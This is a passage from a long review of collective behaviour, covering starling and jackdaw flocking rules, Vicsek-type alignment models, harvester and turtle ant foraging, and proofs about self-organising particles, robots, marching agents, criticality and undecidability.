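Vicsek's agents copy everyone within a fixed distance, which physicists call a *metric* rule. Under a *topological* rule, agents instead copy a fixed number of nearest neighbours, however far away these are. The two rules are hard to tell apart in a single flock, but their predictions differ when flocks vary in density.

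In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues studied starling flocks over Rome's main railway station. They photographed the flocks from several positions at once, ten times a second, and reconstructed each bird's three-dimensional position. They analysed ten flocks, the largest with about 2,600 birds.

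A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly ahead or behind, and more often to the side. This pattern weakens for the second-nearest neighbour, the third and so on. The researchers took the point where it vanished, on average between the sixth and seventh neighbour, as the limit of a bird's interactions.

The average distance between nearest neighbours ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. The limit in metres grew with this spacing (R² = 0.78), while the limit counted in birds showed no relation to it (R² = 0.0002). If starlings used a fixed distance, the limit in metres should have been the same in every flock, so this is strong evidence against a fixed distance in these flocks, which the team had selected for being cohesive and not too dense to reconstruct. The evidence about copying is less direct, because the pattern shows whose positions are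 related, and a bird might take its heading from a different set of neighbours.

The choice of rule matters most when a flock spreads out. In three dimensions, doubling the distance between birds leaves an eighth as many within any given range. A radius that holds ten starlings in Ballerini's densest flock holds only one in the sparsest. A bird that copies whoever is within that radius would therefore lose nearly all its neighbours as the flock scattered. If it copied its nearest six or seven instead, it would still have that many to follow, the furthest being about 1.3 metres away in the dense flock and 2.8 metres away in the sparse one.

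Ballerini's team tested this in a two-dimensional simulation of 200 birds that turned away from a predator as they flew past it. When each bird copied everyone within a fixed distance, the flock most often split into five groups. When each bird copied its three nearest neighbours, the flock most often stayed whole. Lone birds made up 43% of the resulting pieces under the fixed-distance rule and 5% under the three-neighbour rule. Judging by the area they occupied, birds under the fixed-distance rule began with more than three neighbours on average, so a shortage of neighbours at the start does not explain the difference.

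Neither simulated flock had Reynolds's cohesion rule, so the birds stayed together only while they kept the same heading, and nothing would have brought a stray back. Grégoire and Chaté note that Vicsek's agents would also disperse in open space. They stay near one another because any agent that leaves the simulated box re-enters at the opposite edge. When Grégoire and Chaté added a short-range attraction, groups held together in open space but broke up near the point where they began to move as one.

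The same species can follow different rules in different situations. Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, filmed six flocks of jackdaws flying to their roost and ten that had gathered to drive off a model predator. Birds flying to the roost interacted with seven or eight neighbours, however far away they were, while birds mobbing the predator interacted with those within about five metres.

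The mobbing flocks became more ordered as they grew denser, as a distance-based rule predicts, whereas the roost-bound flocks were highly ordered at any density, perhaps partly because they shared a destination. Among the mobbing birds, order rose in proportion to density to the power 0.37, close to the 0.35 that Vicsek's team found in their model. This agreement gives the model only limited support, because Vicsek's figure describes a gradual transition that disappears in large groups, and other rules might produce a similar rise in flocks of at most 120 birds. Marching locusts also become ordered as they get denser, but later experiments indicate that they do not align with their neighbours as the model assumes.

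### Rules that change the transition

In the models so far, an agent responds to each neighbour separately or to their plain average. León, Muolo and colleagues (2026), in *Collective dynamics of higher-order Vicsek model emerging from local conformity interactions*, let agents give more weight to neighbours that go along with the local majority. The heading of agent i then changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = (α/n) Σ sin(θₖ − θᵢ) + (β/n²) Σ sin(2θₖ − θₗ − θᵢ) + noise

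where n is the number of neighbours. The α term is ordinary alignment with each neighbour k. The β term involves three agents at a time, because the pull of neighbour k depends on how its heading compares with that of another neighbour, l. If k and l agree, the agent simply turns towards them. If k heads at 30° and l at 10°, the pull is towards 50°.

In simulations of up to 32,768 agents, order faded smoothly as noise increased when α was at least as large as β, but collapsed abruptly when β dominated. A mean-field approximation explains this difference, because in it disorder is stable when the noise is above √α, but if β is larger than α, an ordered group can stay ordered until the noise reaches (α + β)/(2√β). For α = 0.25 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 0.625. Between them, whether a group stays ordered or disordered depends on how it started.

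This sudden change differs in kind from the one in Vicsek's model, because it appears even when every agent responds to the whole group and bands cannot form. It also requires more than a preference for the majority. Agents must steer away from the headings of neighbours that go against the majority, which they do when β is larger than α. With very weak noise and little ordinary alignment, the agents sometimes settled into two groups moving in opposite directions.

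Horton and Holubec found that slow reactions move the transition but do not otherwise change it. Their agents, up to 131,072 of them in a box 256 units wide, responded to their neighbours' positions and headings from several steps earlier. At every delay tested, order still vanished suddenly and the bands were still present.

Delaying the agents' reactions changed how much noise the group could withstand. At a density of 2, agents that reacted at once lost their common direction when errors in turning reached about 86 degrees either way. With a delay of five steps, they kept it until errors reached about 122 degrees. Horton and Holubec suggest that the delay lets agents average out errors over time. But the delay mainly helped the bands. An evenly spread flock tolerated more noise with a short delay but less with a long one, so bands formed over a wider range of noise.

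## How space, resources and risk shape the group's behaviour

The agents in Vicsek's model move through an empty, uniform square. Real groups live among walls, branches and patches of food, and the same rules can produce different results in different surroundings. In Dussutour's experiments, for instance, ants mostly used one branch of a wide bridge but spread over both branches of a narrow one.

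Space shapes a group's behaviour partly by limiting which agents meet. The distribution of food determines whether calling others to a find is worth the effort. Groups also change their own surroundings, as termites do when they move soil and so shift the places where water evaporates. Two ant species that the Stanford biologist Deborah Gordon has studied in the field, one in the desert and one in the forest canopy, show all three effects.

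### Harvester ants at the nest entrance

The red harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, collects seeds in the deserts of the south-western United States. Wind and floods scatter the seeds, so finding one doesn't mean there are more nearby. Foragers search separately and lay no scent trails to food. They lose water in the dry air while searching, but the colony gets water by breaking down the fat in the seeds they bring back.

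A returning forager drops her seed in a chamber just inside the nest, where other foragers wait. They touch her briefly with their antennae and can smell that she is a forager with food. The more often a waiting ant has such contacts, the more likely she is to leave. Each forager searches until she finds a seed, so when seeds are plentiful, foragers return sooner and contacts are more frequent. But the chamber's temperature and humidity stay constant all morning, so an ant can learn how dry it is outside only by going out.

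Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, model this as a loop in which departing ants later return and prompt others to depart. Each returning forager adds to a stimulus s, which then fades:

ds/dt = −s/τ + kλ_in

Here λ_in is the stream of returning foragers, k is the amount each one adds, and τ sets how long the effect lasts. For the response of the waiting ants, the model borrows the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which neuroscientists use to describe nerve cells:

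ε₁ε₂ dv/dt = v − v³/3 − cu − a + s

ε₁ du/dt = v − cu

The activation v can rise sharply because it reinforces its own growth, and the slower variable u then brings it back down. Such a system is *excitable*, meaning that it rests until a large enough stimulus triggers a full response. Each spike in v represents one ant leaving the nest. The constant a shifts the stimulus level at which spikes begin, ε₁ and ε₂ set how fast v and u change, and c, the *volatility*, sets how readily the foragers respond.

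With c = 1 and the paper's other values, spikes occur while s is between 0.04 and 0.66. One returning ant raises s by 0.3 and keeps it in this range for about 0.8 seconds. Three ants returning together raise s to 0.9, above this range, so departures pause until it falls. The pause represents crowding in the chamber, the narrow entrance tunnel and the minutes foragers need to come up from deeper in the nest.

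Whether foraging continues depends on how many ants each returning forager releases when traffic is light. Traffic never grows if she releases exactly one, but if she releases two, it grows until the limits on departures make ants leave at the same rate as they return. The model therefore has a critical volatility below which there is almost no foraging, and any volatility above 0.53 is enough to keep foraging steady. This figure doesn't describe a real colony, because Pagliara and colleagues chose the other values to suit the model instead of measuring them.

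The model treats each trip outside the nest as a random delay. When ants leave at a steady rate, the number outside is that rate multiplied by the average trip length. If one ant leaves every four seconds and trips last ten minutes, about 150 ants are out at any time.

### What the desert colonies did

Pagliara and colleagues recorded foraging ants crossing a line about a metre from the nest in New Mexico, on summer mornings from 2015 to 2017. Departures usually rose first, then the outgoing and incoming rates evened out for tens of minutes to several hours. On the same day in August 2016, one colony levelled off at about 0.25 ants per second and another at about 0.65. On a dry morning in 2015, a third colony's foragers were back by 11 o'clock and had not reached a steady rate. Four days later, when the air was cooler and the average humidity was 77% instead of 53%, that colony reached one.

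To account for the weather, the model lets a forager change her volatility after her first trip, when she has felt the conditions outside. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The physiology of forager hydration and variation among harvester ant (Pogonomyrmex barbatus) colonies* (2019), Friedman, Greene and Gordon found that hydrated foragers made more trips than unhydrated nestmates, and that the difference grew with the risk of drying out.

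An earlier field experiment found that humid air does not always increase foraging. In *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013) stopped returning foragers from entering the nest for a few minutes in 94 trials with 17 colonies. They used the departures that followed to estimate how strongly each returning forager stimulated others to leave. The effect was stronger in humid conditions, but the foraging rate was no higher, probably because a strong response to each returning ant makes little difference when seeds are scarce and few ants return.

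The same experiment gives some evidence against the idea that colonies forage at different rates because their ants differ in volatility. The 17 colonies differed consistently in foraging rate, but the team found no significant difference in how they responded to returning foragers. With an average of five or six trials per colony, the experiment could have missed a difference.

Colonies in the same area can also react differently to the same weather. Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, followed 93 colonies for at least two summers each between 2016 and 2021. In most of the years observed, 35 of them (38%) foraged at least 20% less on the driest days than on the most humid ones. Another 22 did so rarely or never. Workers live for about a year, so a lasting difference would have to reappear in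 each new generation.

Luck could account for part of this consistency. If every colony had a 50% chance of passing the 20% mark each year, about 35% would have qualified by chance, and with a 40% chance, about 23% would have. The real chance was probably below 50%, since in every year except 2018 most of the colonies that cut back did so by less than 20%. Physical differences between the ants are further evidence that the colonies differ. Friedman and colleagues found that foragers from colonies that cut back in dry conditions lose water and coordination faster than foragers from colonies that do not.

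Colonies did not cut back foraging at a fixed level of humidity. In 2018 many colonies foraged less on days when the maximum humidity was about 70%, but in 2016 foraging had been high at that level. In 2020 and 2021, humidity had no detectable effect on the colonies as a whole.

### Turtle ants in the canopy

The turtle ant *Cephalotes goniodontus* lives in the trees of tropical forest in western Mexico and never comes down. Its trails join several nests to temporary food sources, and *Colony life history of the tropical arboreal ant, Cephalotes goniodontus* reports that a network can extend at least 100 metres.

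Ants on the ground can straighten a trail, or bend it where the surface changes. Turtle ants can only follow branches and vines that touch, so they can't cut corners or choose where to put junctions, and they walk two to five metres for every metre of straight distance.

Chandrasekhar, Gordon and Navlakha (2018), in *A distributed algorithm to maintain and repair the trail networks of arboreal ants*, looked for the rule the ants follow at junctions. In the rule they favoured, an ant has probability 1 − q of taking the branch with the most scent. Otherwise she considers the next strongest branch in the same way. She never turns straight back. Each ant adds one unit of scent to every branch she walks along, and a fixed fraction of the scent evaporates at each step.

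The team fitted the rule to 773 choices that ants made at 13 junctions. The best fit had q = 0.20 and evaporation of 2% per step. With that value of q, an ant with three branches ahead, each with a different strength of scent, would take the strongest 80% of the time, the second strongest 16% and the weakest 4%.

The ants' choices fitted better with a rule in which they choose branches in proportion to scent, with a 5% chance of trying an unscented one. Under this rule, the observed choices had a geometric mean probability of 0.64, compared with 0.59 under the ranking rule and 0.38 under random choice. But simulated ants that chose in proportion to scent spread over many paths, whereas real turtle ants converge on one, so Chandrasekhar and colleagues preferred the ranking rule. Argentine ants posed a similar puzzle, since their individual response to scent also looked too weak to make a colony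 commit to one branch.

When a branch breaks, turtle ants that reach the gap have to try branches without scent. An ant that gets to the far side can follow the old trail from there to the next nest. The ants walk their trails in both directions, so they search from both sides of the gap. In simulations on a grid, searching from both sides raised the rate of successful repairs from 14% to 70%.

Meanwhile, the dead end has to become less attractive to the ants. If no scent is added, a branch takes about 114 steps to fall from ten units of scent to one. The simulated ants also stop laying scent on their way back from a dead end. Nobody had seen turtle ants do this, but without it the simulated ants could not reliably repair even the simplest network.

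### One rule in several layouts

Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the ranking rule 50 times on each of six layouts, using 100 ants, 1,000 steps and the same settings each time.

| Layout | Ways round the break | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One, after avoiding a dead end | 100% |
| Simple | Two | 98% |
| Medium | Six | 84% |
| Full grid | Very many, the shortest adding only three links | 70% |
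| Sparse grid | Ants must first go back at least one junction | 54% |
| European main roads | A real road network | 70% |

With 50 runs, the difference between 70% and 54% could be due to chance, but the difference between 54% and 100% is far too large to be. More routes did not make repair easier. On the full grid, a short detour was always close by, but the ants had to agree on one of a huge number of possible paths.

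Turtle ants seem to avoid trail layouts with many junctions, where they could lose one another. For *Better tired than lost* (2021), Chandrasekhar, Marshall and colleagues mapped 36 daily trail networks from four colonies, along with the surrounding vegetation. They compared each with 100,000 random networks linking the same nests and food. On average, the ants' networks had fewer junctions than about 97% of the random ones. The ants' routes were short overall because they had few junctions, since the stretches between junctions were of ordinary length.

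The team also graded the crossings at each junction by difficulty, from 1, where the plant offers a single way across, to 4, where wind or a gap keeps changing the way across. The grades depended only on the vegetation. The ants' networks had easier crossings than about 92% of the random networks.

The fitted rule suggests why junctions cause problems. If one ant in five tries another branch at each junction, only about a third of ants pass five junctions without straying, and about a tenth pass ten. A stray ant also lays scent, which can lead others off the trail. *Distributed algorithms from arboreal ants for the shortest path problem* builds on this idea in a model where traffic flows both ways along a trail and some of it is lost at every junction.

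One of the four colonies showed no significant preference for easy crossings over short branches, and another showed no significant preference for having few junctions over short branches. The 36 networks are also not independent, because a colony's trails change little from one day to the next.

### Changing the ground or the food

The turtle ant maps compare what the ants used with what was available, but they do not show what a colony would do in a different tree. A field experiment with leaf-cutter ants, *Branching angles reflect a trade-off between reducing trail maintenance costs*, comes closer. Researchers chose five nests in open ground and five in forest. They planted a palatable tree seedling one to three metres from each nest's busiest trail and watched the ants build a branch trail to it.

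Suppose the seedling is two metres from the trail. A branch trail at a right angle is two metres long, the shortest the ants could build and maintain. A branch at 45 degrees is 2.8 metres long but joins the main trail nearer the nest, which makes each trip 1.2 metres shorter. The right angle is better where trails take a lot of work to maintain, but heavy traffic favours the slanting branch. The paper interprets the angles as the result of this trade-off. Because each colony stayed in its own habitat, other differences between the open-ground and forest nests could also have affected the angles.

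The layout of food can determine whether negative feedback is useful. *Negative feedback may suppress variation to improve collective foraging performance* simulates 200 foragers dividing themselves among three patches of quality 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In a mean-field approximation, the foragers reach the target division with or without stop signals, the negative feedback in the model. In the simulations, groups without stop signals often settle far from the target, while groups with them fluctuate more but stay close to it. Harvester ants don't need to divide themselves among patches, because their seeds are scattered.

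### Gordon's hypothesis

In *The Ecology of Collective Behavior*, Gordon (2014) proposed that a group's surroundings shape how it evolves to regulate itself. A group should keep going until something inhibits it if its activity uses few resources, and stay inactive until something stimulates it if its activity uses many.

The essay also predicts that scattered food suits separate searching, while food in unpredictable patches suits rapid recruitment. If patches last, members can rely on fixed habits. Red wood ants, which feed on the sugary excretions of aphids in trees, keep to one trail all their lives, even when there is better food elsewhere. The essay similarly predicts that stable surroundings allow permanent, specialised connections, while disturbance that often breaks connections favours spare ones and interchangeable members.

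Harvester ants fit the prediction about the resources that foraging uses, since each trip uses up water and foragers wait for others to return with food before leaving. In humid tropical forests, where searching uses little water, ants keep visiting food until they meet ants from other colonies. Turtle ants also usually stop foraging when other ant species appear, according to the mapping study. Friedman's results are perhaps better evidence, because they compare colonies of one species in one habitat. Colonies whose foragers dry out faster reduce their foraging more on dry days.

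The tropical cases are harder to interpret. Ants lose little water while searching in humid forests, but these forests are also full of competing ants, and retreating from rivals might benefit a colony however much water a trip used. Turtle ants only partly fit the prediction about disturbance. Their trails form a ring with traffic in both directions, which helps them recover from breaks, but the ants gradually abandon the small loops that would give them spare routes.

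Many groups also use both positive and negative feedback. *Socially driven negative feedback regulates activity and energy use in ant colonies* compares a model with data from real colonies. In the model, active ants stimulate inactive ones when activity is low and inhibit one another when it is high. Honeybees recruit one another with dances and restrain one another with stop signals. To place such groups in Gordon's scheme, researchers would have to find out what members do when they receive no signals.

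An experimenter can test the hypothesis by preventing foragers from returning to the nest. If no harvester ants return for long enough, the waiting foragers tend to go back down into the nest. In a species that loses little by foraging, the hypothesis predicts that ants would keep leaving. It would be weakened if they stopped, or if foragers kept going out in a species whose ants lose a lot on each trip. Gordon describes tendencies, so a single exception would not refute them, but a comparison of many species could. Related species in wet and dry habitats would be especially useful to compare because they share much of their ancestry.

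For harvester ants, evidence of natural selection supports the hypothesis beyond its fit to known cases. Early in the drought that began around 2000, colonies that foraged less in dry conditions produced more offspring colonies. Gordon and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last, because as the drought deepens these colonies may fail to store enough food, especially if their neighbours keep foraging. Such selection can change how much colonies reduce foraging in dry conditions, but it does not explain how their ancestors came to wait for returning foragers.

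Gordon's essay extends the scheme to immune cells, gene circuits and TCP, the protocol that manages traffic on the internet. TCP sends more data when it receives a signal that earlier data has arrived, much as harvester ants leave when others return. But engineers designed TCP, so the resemblance shows that the method works without explaining how ants came to use it. In a 2026 talk, *The ecology of collective behavior in changing environments*, Gordon still presented these ideas as hypotheses. The examples in the 2014 essay cannot test them independently, because Gordon already knew both the surroundings and the form of regulation when matching the two. A stronger test would predict the feedback in a species where nobody has yet studied it.

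## When structure forms: thresholds, proofs and limits of prediction

Gordon's hypothesis links a group's surroundings to the way it regulates itself, but gives no threshold at which the group's behaviour should change. A full theory would use the members' rules, their number, the noise and the surroundings to predict which structure will form, how long it will take and whether the group's past makes a difference. Duan and colleagues' simulations come close to this for noise and density in the Vicsek model. Researchers have measured real animal groups under only a few combinations of these conditions, but mathematicians have proved what some artificial agents will do across whole ranges of conditions.

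### How many ants a trail needs

One measured threshold is the number of Pharaoh's ants needed to maintain a foraging trail. *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations* (Myers, 2006) describes an experiment that Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks published in 2001. They placed a feeder of sugar solution 50 centimetres from a nest box and counted the ants at the feeder at fixed intervals. They also ran a control without the feeder to estimate how often ants would find the food by chance. In colonies of fewer than about 600 ants, the number at the feeder did not increase. In larger colonies it did, though not in every trial.

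The team's mean-field equation for the number of ants at the feeder, x, in a colony of n ants is

dx/dt = (α + βx)(n − x) − sx / (s + x)

Each of the other n − x ants finds the food by chance at rate α or by following the trail at rate βx. An ant on the trail loses it at rate s/(s + x), which falls as traffic grows and the scent gets stronger. (Myers prints a minus sign before βx, but the steady-state equation in the same essay requires a plus.)

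The equation can have two stable outcomes. With the illustrative values α = 0.0045, β = 0.0002 and s = 10, a colony of 300 always ends up with about two ants at the feeder. A colony of 700 settles at about seven if it starts with fewer than 37 ants there, but if it starts with more, the number climbs until most of the colony is at the feeder. With these values, colonies of fewer than about 415 ants never keep a trail, colonies of more than about 815 always form one, and between those sizes the outcome depends on how many ants start at the feeder.

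To test whether history matters in real colonies, the experimenters gave some colonies a head start by putting the feeder next to the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moving it back to 50 centimetres. The head start made no significant difference in colonies of 300 ants. In colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with the head start and 2.6 without it. Myers gives both averages as plus or minus 3.3, so the evidence for two stable states is a statistical difference between overlapping results.

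Chance differences in the proportion of foragers could explain why some colonies of more than 600 ants failed to form a trail. They are less likely to explain the effect of the head start, because they should occur equally often with and without it. The equation is less accurate on quantities. It treats every ant as a potential forager, and with the illustrative values it predicts that over 600 of 700 ants will go to the feeder, whereas the observed increases were only a handful of ants.

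Foraging method also varies with colony size across ant species. Planqué, van den Berg and Franks (2010) report in *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants* that ants with very small colonies tend to forage alone, while those with small to medium colonies lead nestmates to food one at a time or in groups. Species with larger colonies use scent trails. The correlation is loose, and these species also differ in many other ways.

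A group can also cross more than one threshold as its numbers grow. On Dussutour's bridges, traffic settles on one branch as it gets heavier, then spreads over both as it gets heavier still. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes the same sequence when the branches lead to different food sources.

### When particles must gather

A proof can cover every group that follows a given rule, while a measured threshold applies only to the species and enclosure tested. In *A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems*, Cannon, Daymude and colleagues (2016) proved when simple particles gather into a compact cluster and when they stay spread out.

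The particles occupy a triangular grid, where each site has six neighbours, and they start as one connected cluster. At each step, a particle chosen at random picks a neighbouring site at random. If the site is empty, the particle compares its present number of neighbours, e, with the number it would have there, e′. It moves with probability

min(1, λ^(e′ − e))

as long as the move would not split the cluster or make a hole, which it can check from the sites nearby. The bias λ sets how strongly particles prefer company. At λ = 4, a particle always accepts a permitted move that takes it from one neighbour to three, but makes the reverse move only one time in 16.

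Cannon and colleagues proved that a large group of particles almost certainly ends up stretched out if λ is below 2.17, with a perimeter that is at least a fixed fraction of the longest possible. This holds even when λ is above 1, which biases particles towards having more neighbours. If λ is above 2 + √2, or about 3.41, the group almost certainly ends up compact, with a perimeter no more than a fixed multiple of the shortest possible. The proofs do not cover values between 2.17 and 2 + √2.

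The proofs depend on counting shapes. The team chose the move probabilities so that, in the long run, the probability of any particular shape with perimeter p is proportional to λ^(−p). Each extra unit of perimeter therefore makes a shape λ times less likely. But there are many more shapes with long perimeters than with short ones. The outline of each shape corresponds to a loop on a honeycomb grid that never crosses itself, and mathematicians know how fast the number of such loops can grow. It follows that the number of shapes with perimeter p grows no faster than about 3.41^p, so their total probability is at most roughly proportional to

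(3.41 / λ)^p

When λ is above 3.41, this shrinks as p increases, and all the long shapes together have almost no chance of occurring.

With a weaker bias, shapes with long perimeters are more likely overall because there are so many of them. For 100 particles, the shortest possible perimeter is 32 and the longest is 198. The particles can form about 6 × 10²⁹ different strings that zigzag from left to right, each with the longest perimeter. At λ = 1.3, a given compact shape is about 10¹⁹ times as likely as any one of these strings, but the strings together are still far more likely. A more precise count extends this argument to λ = 2.17.

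The theorem that guarantees gathering sets only a loose limit for small groups. At λ = 4, the limit is about 8.75 times the minimum perimeter. For 100 particles that would be 280, which is longer than any perimeter they could form. In a simulation at λ = 4, 100 particles that began in a line gathered within five million steps. At λ = 2, they had not gathered after 20 million steps.

No one has proved a limit on how long gathering takes, either. In the simulations, doubling the number of particles multiplied the time by about ten, so 800 particles would need roughly a thousand times as many steps as 100. Given enough time, the starting shape makes no difference, because the particles can get from any shape without holes to any other. In the colonies of 700 ants, by contrast, the head start still had an effect after the feeder had moved.

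### A test with simple robots

Real robots would have trouble following this rule, since they would have to stay connected and count neighbours at a site before reaching it. Li, Dutta and colleagues removed both requirements in *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (2020). Their particles can separate, and a particle that currently has n neighbours moves to an empty site with probability λ^(−n). The team proved that a large enough number of these particles in an enclosed area will gather if λ is above 5.66 and disperse if it is between 0.98 and 1.02.

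This leaves a wide gap. Li and colleagues used a related equation for continuous materials to estimate that the change comes at about λ = 1.33, but their simulation of 400 particles stayed dispersed at 1.5. The Ising model of a magnet may be a better guide, because their rule is mathematically equivalent to it in the long run. Physicists know the magnet's threshold exactly, and it corresponds to λ = 3 on this grid when half the sites are full.

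The robots they built to test the idea have no digital computer and do not communicate. Each is a small cylinder on bristles, driven in rough circles by a vibrating motor, with loose magnets round the edge that attract other robots. Because a robot with more neighbours is harder to pull away, stronger magnets act like a larger λ. Thirty robots stayed dispersed when the magnets' pull equalled the weight of 5 grams, and gathered when it equalled the weight of 19 grams. In simulations of the robots, the largest cluster grew abruptly as the magnets got stronger.

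Gathering also helped the robots move a load. When the experimenters added a 60-gram box, robots with strong magnets moved it a median of 7.9 centimetres in 12 minutes, compared with 0.9 centimetres for those with weak magnets.

The theorem does not strictly apply to these robots, because their circular paths break its assumption that moves are reversible. The difference shows in the shape of the clusters. The perimeter of a compact cluster should grow as the number of members to the power 0.5, but in simulations of 400 robots the exponent was 0.66. The robots also tended to collect along the walls and in the corners, so the team used a gentle flow of air to keep them away.

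### Marching round a ring

Other proofs concern agents that must agree on a direction. They were inspired by an experiment that Buhl and colleagues published in 2006, in which desert locusts marched around a ring-shaped arena. According to Myers, sparse groups had no lasting common direction. At intermediate densities, the locusts marched together but sometimes all turned around, while dense groups kept the same direction throughout the trials.

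*A Locust-Inspired Model of Collective Marching on Rings* (Amir, Agmon and Bruckstein, 2022) describes m agents marching on a ring of k circular tracks, each with n places. An agent keeps marching clockwise or anticlockwise until it comes face to face with one going the other way. One of the two, chosen at random, then turns around. Agents can change tracks to avoid such a meeting, but only to join others going their way.

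On a single track, the agents all reach a common direction in an average of no more than

m² + 2(n − m)

steps. For 50 agents on a track of 100 places, this is 2,600 steps, and for 10 agents it is 280. The proof follows blocks of neighbouring agents that share a direction. Blocks can grow, shrink or merge, but no new ones can appear. Where two blocks meet, the boundary shifts back and forth at random until one of them disappears.

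With several tracks, the agents on each track come to agree, but agents on different tracks can march in opposite directions forever. Amir and colleagues proved that all the agents will eventually agree if they sometimes pause or change track at random, as long as there is at least one empty place. Noise therefore helps the whole group agree in this model, although it disrupts order in Vicsek's.

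The proofs do not specify how often agents change track when they have the chance, but simulations showed that this affects how quickly they agree. In an arena with 30 tracks of 30 places, with about a tenth of the places occupied, agents that changed whenever they could reached agreement within every track in 13.5 steps on average, compared with about 25 if they never changed. But changing this often delayed agreement across tracks. In sparse arenas, when these agents also had a 2% chance per step of trying a random change, full agreement took about 1,974 steps, compared with 232 when agents made only the random changes. Agents that moved onto a track of opponents could often return to their old track before meeting any of them.

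Buhl's team explained marching by alignment, but the agents in Amir and colleagues' model march together even though they resist changing direction. They also end up moving in the same direction at every density, so their rule does not account for the disorder in sparse groups of locusts. Amir and colleagues note that occasional spontaneous turns would allow the group to switch direction, more often at low density than at high.

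### Do living groups stay near a threshold?

Some researchers think that animal groups keep themselves close to the threshold between order and disorder, because they respond best there. This is the *criticality hypothesis*. Its reasoning can be seen in the mean-field equation for alignment, where a group is disordered if the noise D is above ½. Suppose a weak signal, h, also pulls every agent in one direction. The polarisation then changes at the rate

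dp/dt = h − (D − ½) p

and settles at h/(D − ½). This is 10h when D = 0.6 and 100h when D = 0.51, so the group closer to the threshold responds ten times as strongly. It also takes about ten times as long to do so, and it magnifies random disturbances as well as useful signals.

Much of the evidence from fish concerns turning. A fish that turns may prompt its neighbours to turn, and they may prompt others, producing a cascade. If each turning fish sets off an average of b more, and b is below 1, a cascade in a large school involves an average of 1/(1 − b) fish, which is 2 when b = 0.5 and 10 when b = 0.9. Cascades stay small when b is well below 1, occur in all sizes at the threshold of b = 1, and in some cases spread through the whole school when b is above 1.

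*Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish* (2023) examined cascades of spontaneous turns in fish swimming freely in a tank. De Lamo and colleagues report that these cascades have no typical size or duration and come in clusters, like earthquake aftershocks. However, *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish* (2021) places fleeing fish below the threshold, where an alarm tends to die out. This could keep a school from fleeing at every false alarm.

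The two findings may be compatible, because spontaneous turning and escape are different behaviours, and there is some evidence that groups move closer to or further from the threshold as their needs change. But if any distance from the threshold can count as such an adjustment, researchers can test the hypothesis only by predicting the distance in advance.

The best-known evidence from birds comes from starlings. Andrea Cavagna and colleagues found in 2010 that when a starling departs from its flock's average velocity, distant birds tend to depart from it in a similar way, over distances that grow with the size of the flock. Physicists expect this for direction in any well-ordered flock, because nothing holds the flock to one direction and even a weak influence can travel far. Long-range correlations in speed are stronger evidence that a flock is near a threshold, because birds have a preferred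 speed that should damp such influences. William Bialek and colleagues argued in 2014 that the speed correlations in starling flocks do indicate a nearby threshold.

Cascades of all sizes can also have other causes. Suppose that a school's cascades always have a typical size, but that this size changes with the light or the fishes' hunger. At any one time, the share of cascades larger than s is e^(−rs), where r is large when cascades are small. If r varies over the day with probability density e^(−r), the share over the whole day is

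∫ e^(−rs) e^(−r) dr = 1 / (1 + s)

with r running from zero to infinity. One cascade in 11 is then larger than 10, and one in 101 is larger than 100. The combined record has no typical size, although the school was never at a threshold. David Schwab and colleagues showed in 2014 that a hidden influence shared by all members can produce another supposed sign of criticality in a similar way.

Klamser and Romanczuk (2020), in *Collective predator evasion*, modelled a school of fish evading a predator. The school benefited from being at the threshold because of how the fish were arranged there, not because they responded best to the predator. But natural selection acting on individuals did not generally bring unrelated fish to the threshold. The hypothesis that groups sit at the threshold tacitly assumes selection for what is best for the group, which is implausible when unrelated animals keep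 joining and leaving.

A stronger test would be to change a group's size or density and see whether its members adjust until they are near the threshold again. Observing a group under only one set of conditions cannot show this.

### What no general procedure can predict

Knowing all of a system's rules does not always make its behaviour predictable. Langton's ant, a simulated agent that Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, moves on an endless grid of white and black squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, switches the square's colour and steps forward. The colours it leaves behind guide it when it returns. On an all-white grid, it wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a 104-step cycle that moves it diagonally away for ever.

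Anahí Gajardo, Andrés Moreira and Eric Goles proved in 2002 that Langton's ant can carry out any computation if it starts on a suitable pattern of squares. The pattern acts as the program and may have to be infinite, but a finite description can specify it.

No procedure can tell, for every such pattern, whether a certain arrangement of colours will ever appear. A programmer can translate any computer program into a pattern where that arrangement appears if and only if the program finishes, so the procedure would also reveal whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If it were possible, a programmer could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is that it will finish and finishing otherwise. Questions that no procedure can answer correctly in every case are called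 *undecidable*.

This rules out a single procedure that always gives the right answer about the unlimited future of every rule and starting pattern, but some questions about such systems can still be answered. For instance, Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved that Langton's ant eventually leaves any limited area, whatever pattern it starts on. Anyone can also find out what it will do in the next million steps by running it.

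The result also does not apply to a finite group with fixed rules and no noise. Such a group has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat one, and a long enough simulation would show everything it will do. That simulation can still be too long to run, since even 100 squares that can each be one of two colours have about 10³⁰ possible patterns.

Noise leaves only probabilities to predict, and these are sometimes easier to work out than individual movements. But noise does not always remove the limit on prediction. Péter Gács designed an infinite row of cells that computes reliably even though every cell sometimes makes random errors.

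Proofs about particular families of rules are possible because they do not require tracing every step. Cannon's team chose move probabilities that lead to a known long-run distribution, and on Amir's single track the number of opposing blocks can only fall. Engineers can look for rules with properties like these when they design a swarm, but biologists have to study the rules that animals follow, which may have no such property.

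## Finding out which local rules a group really follows

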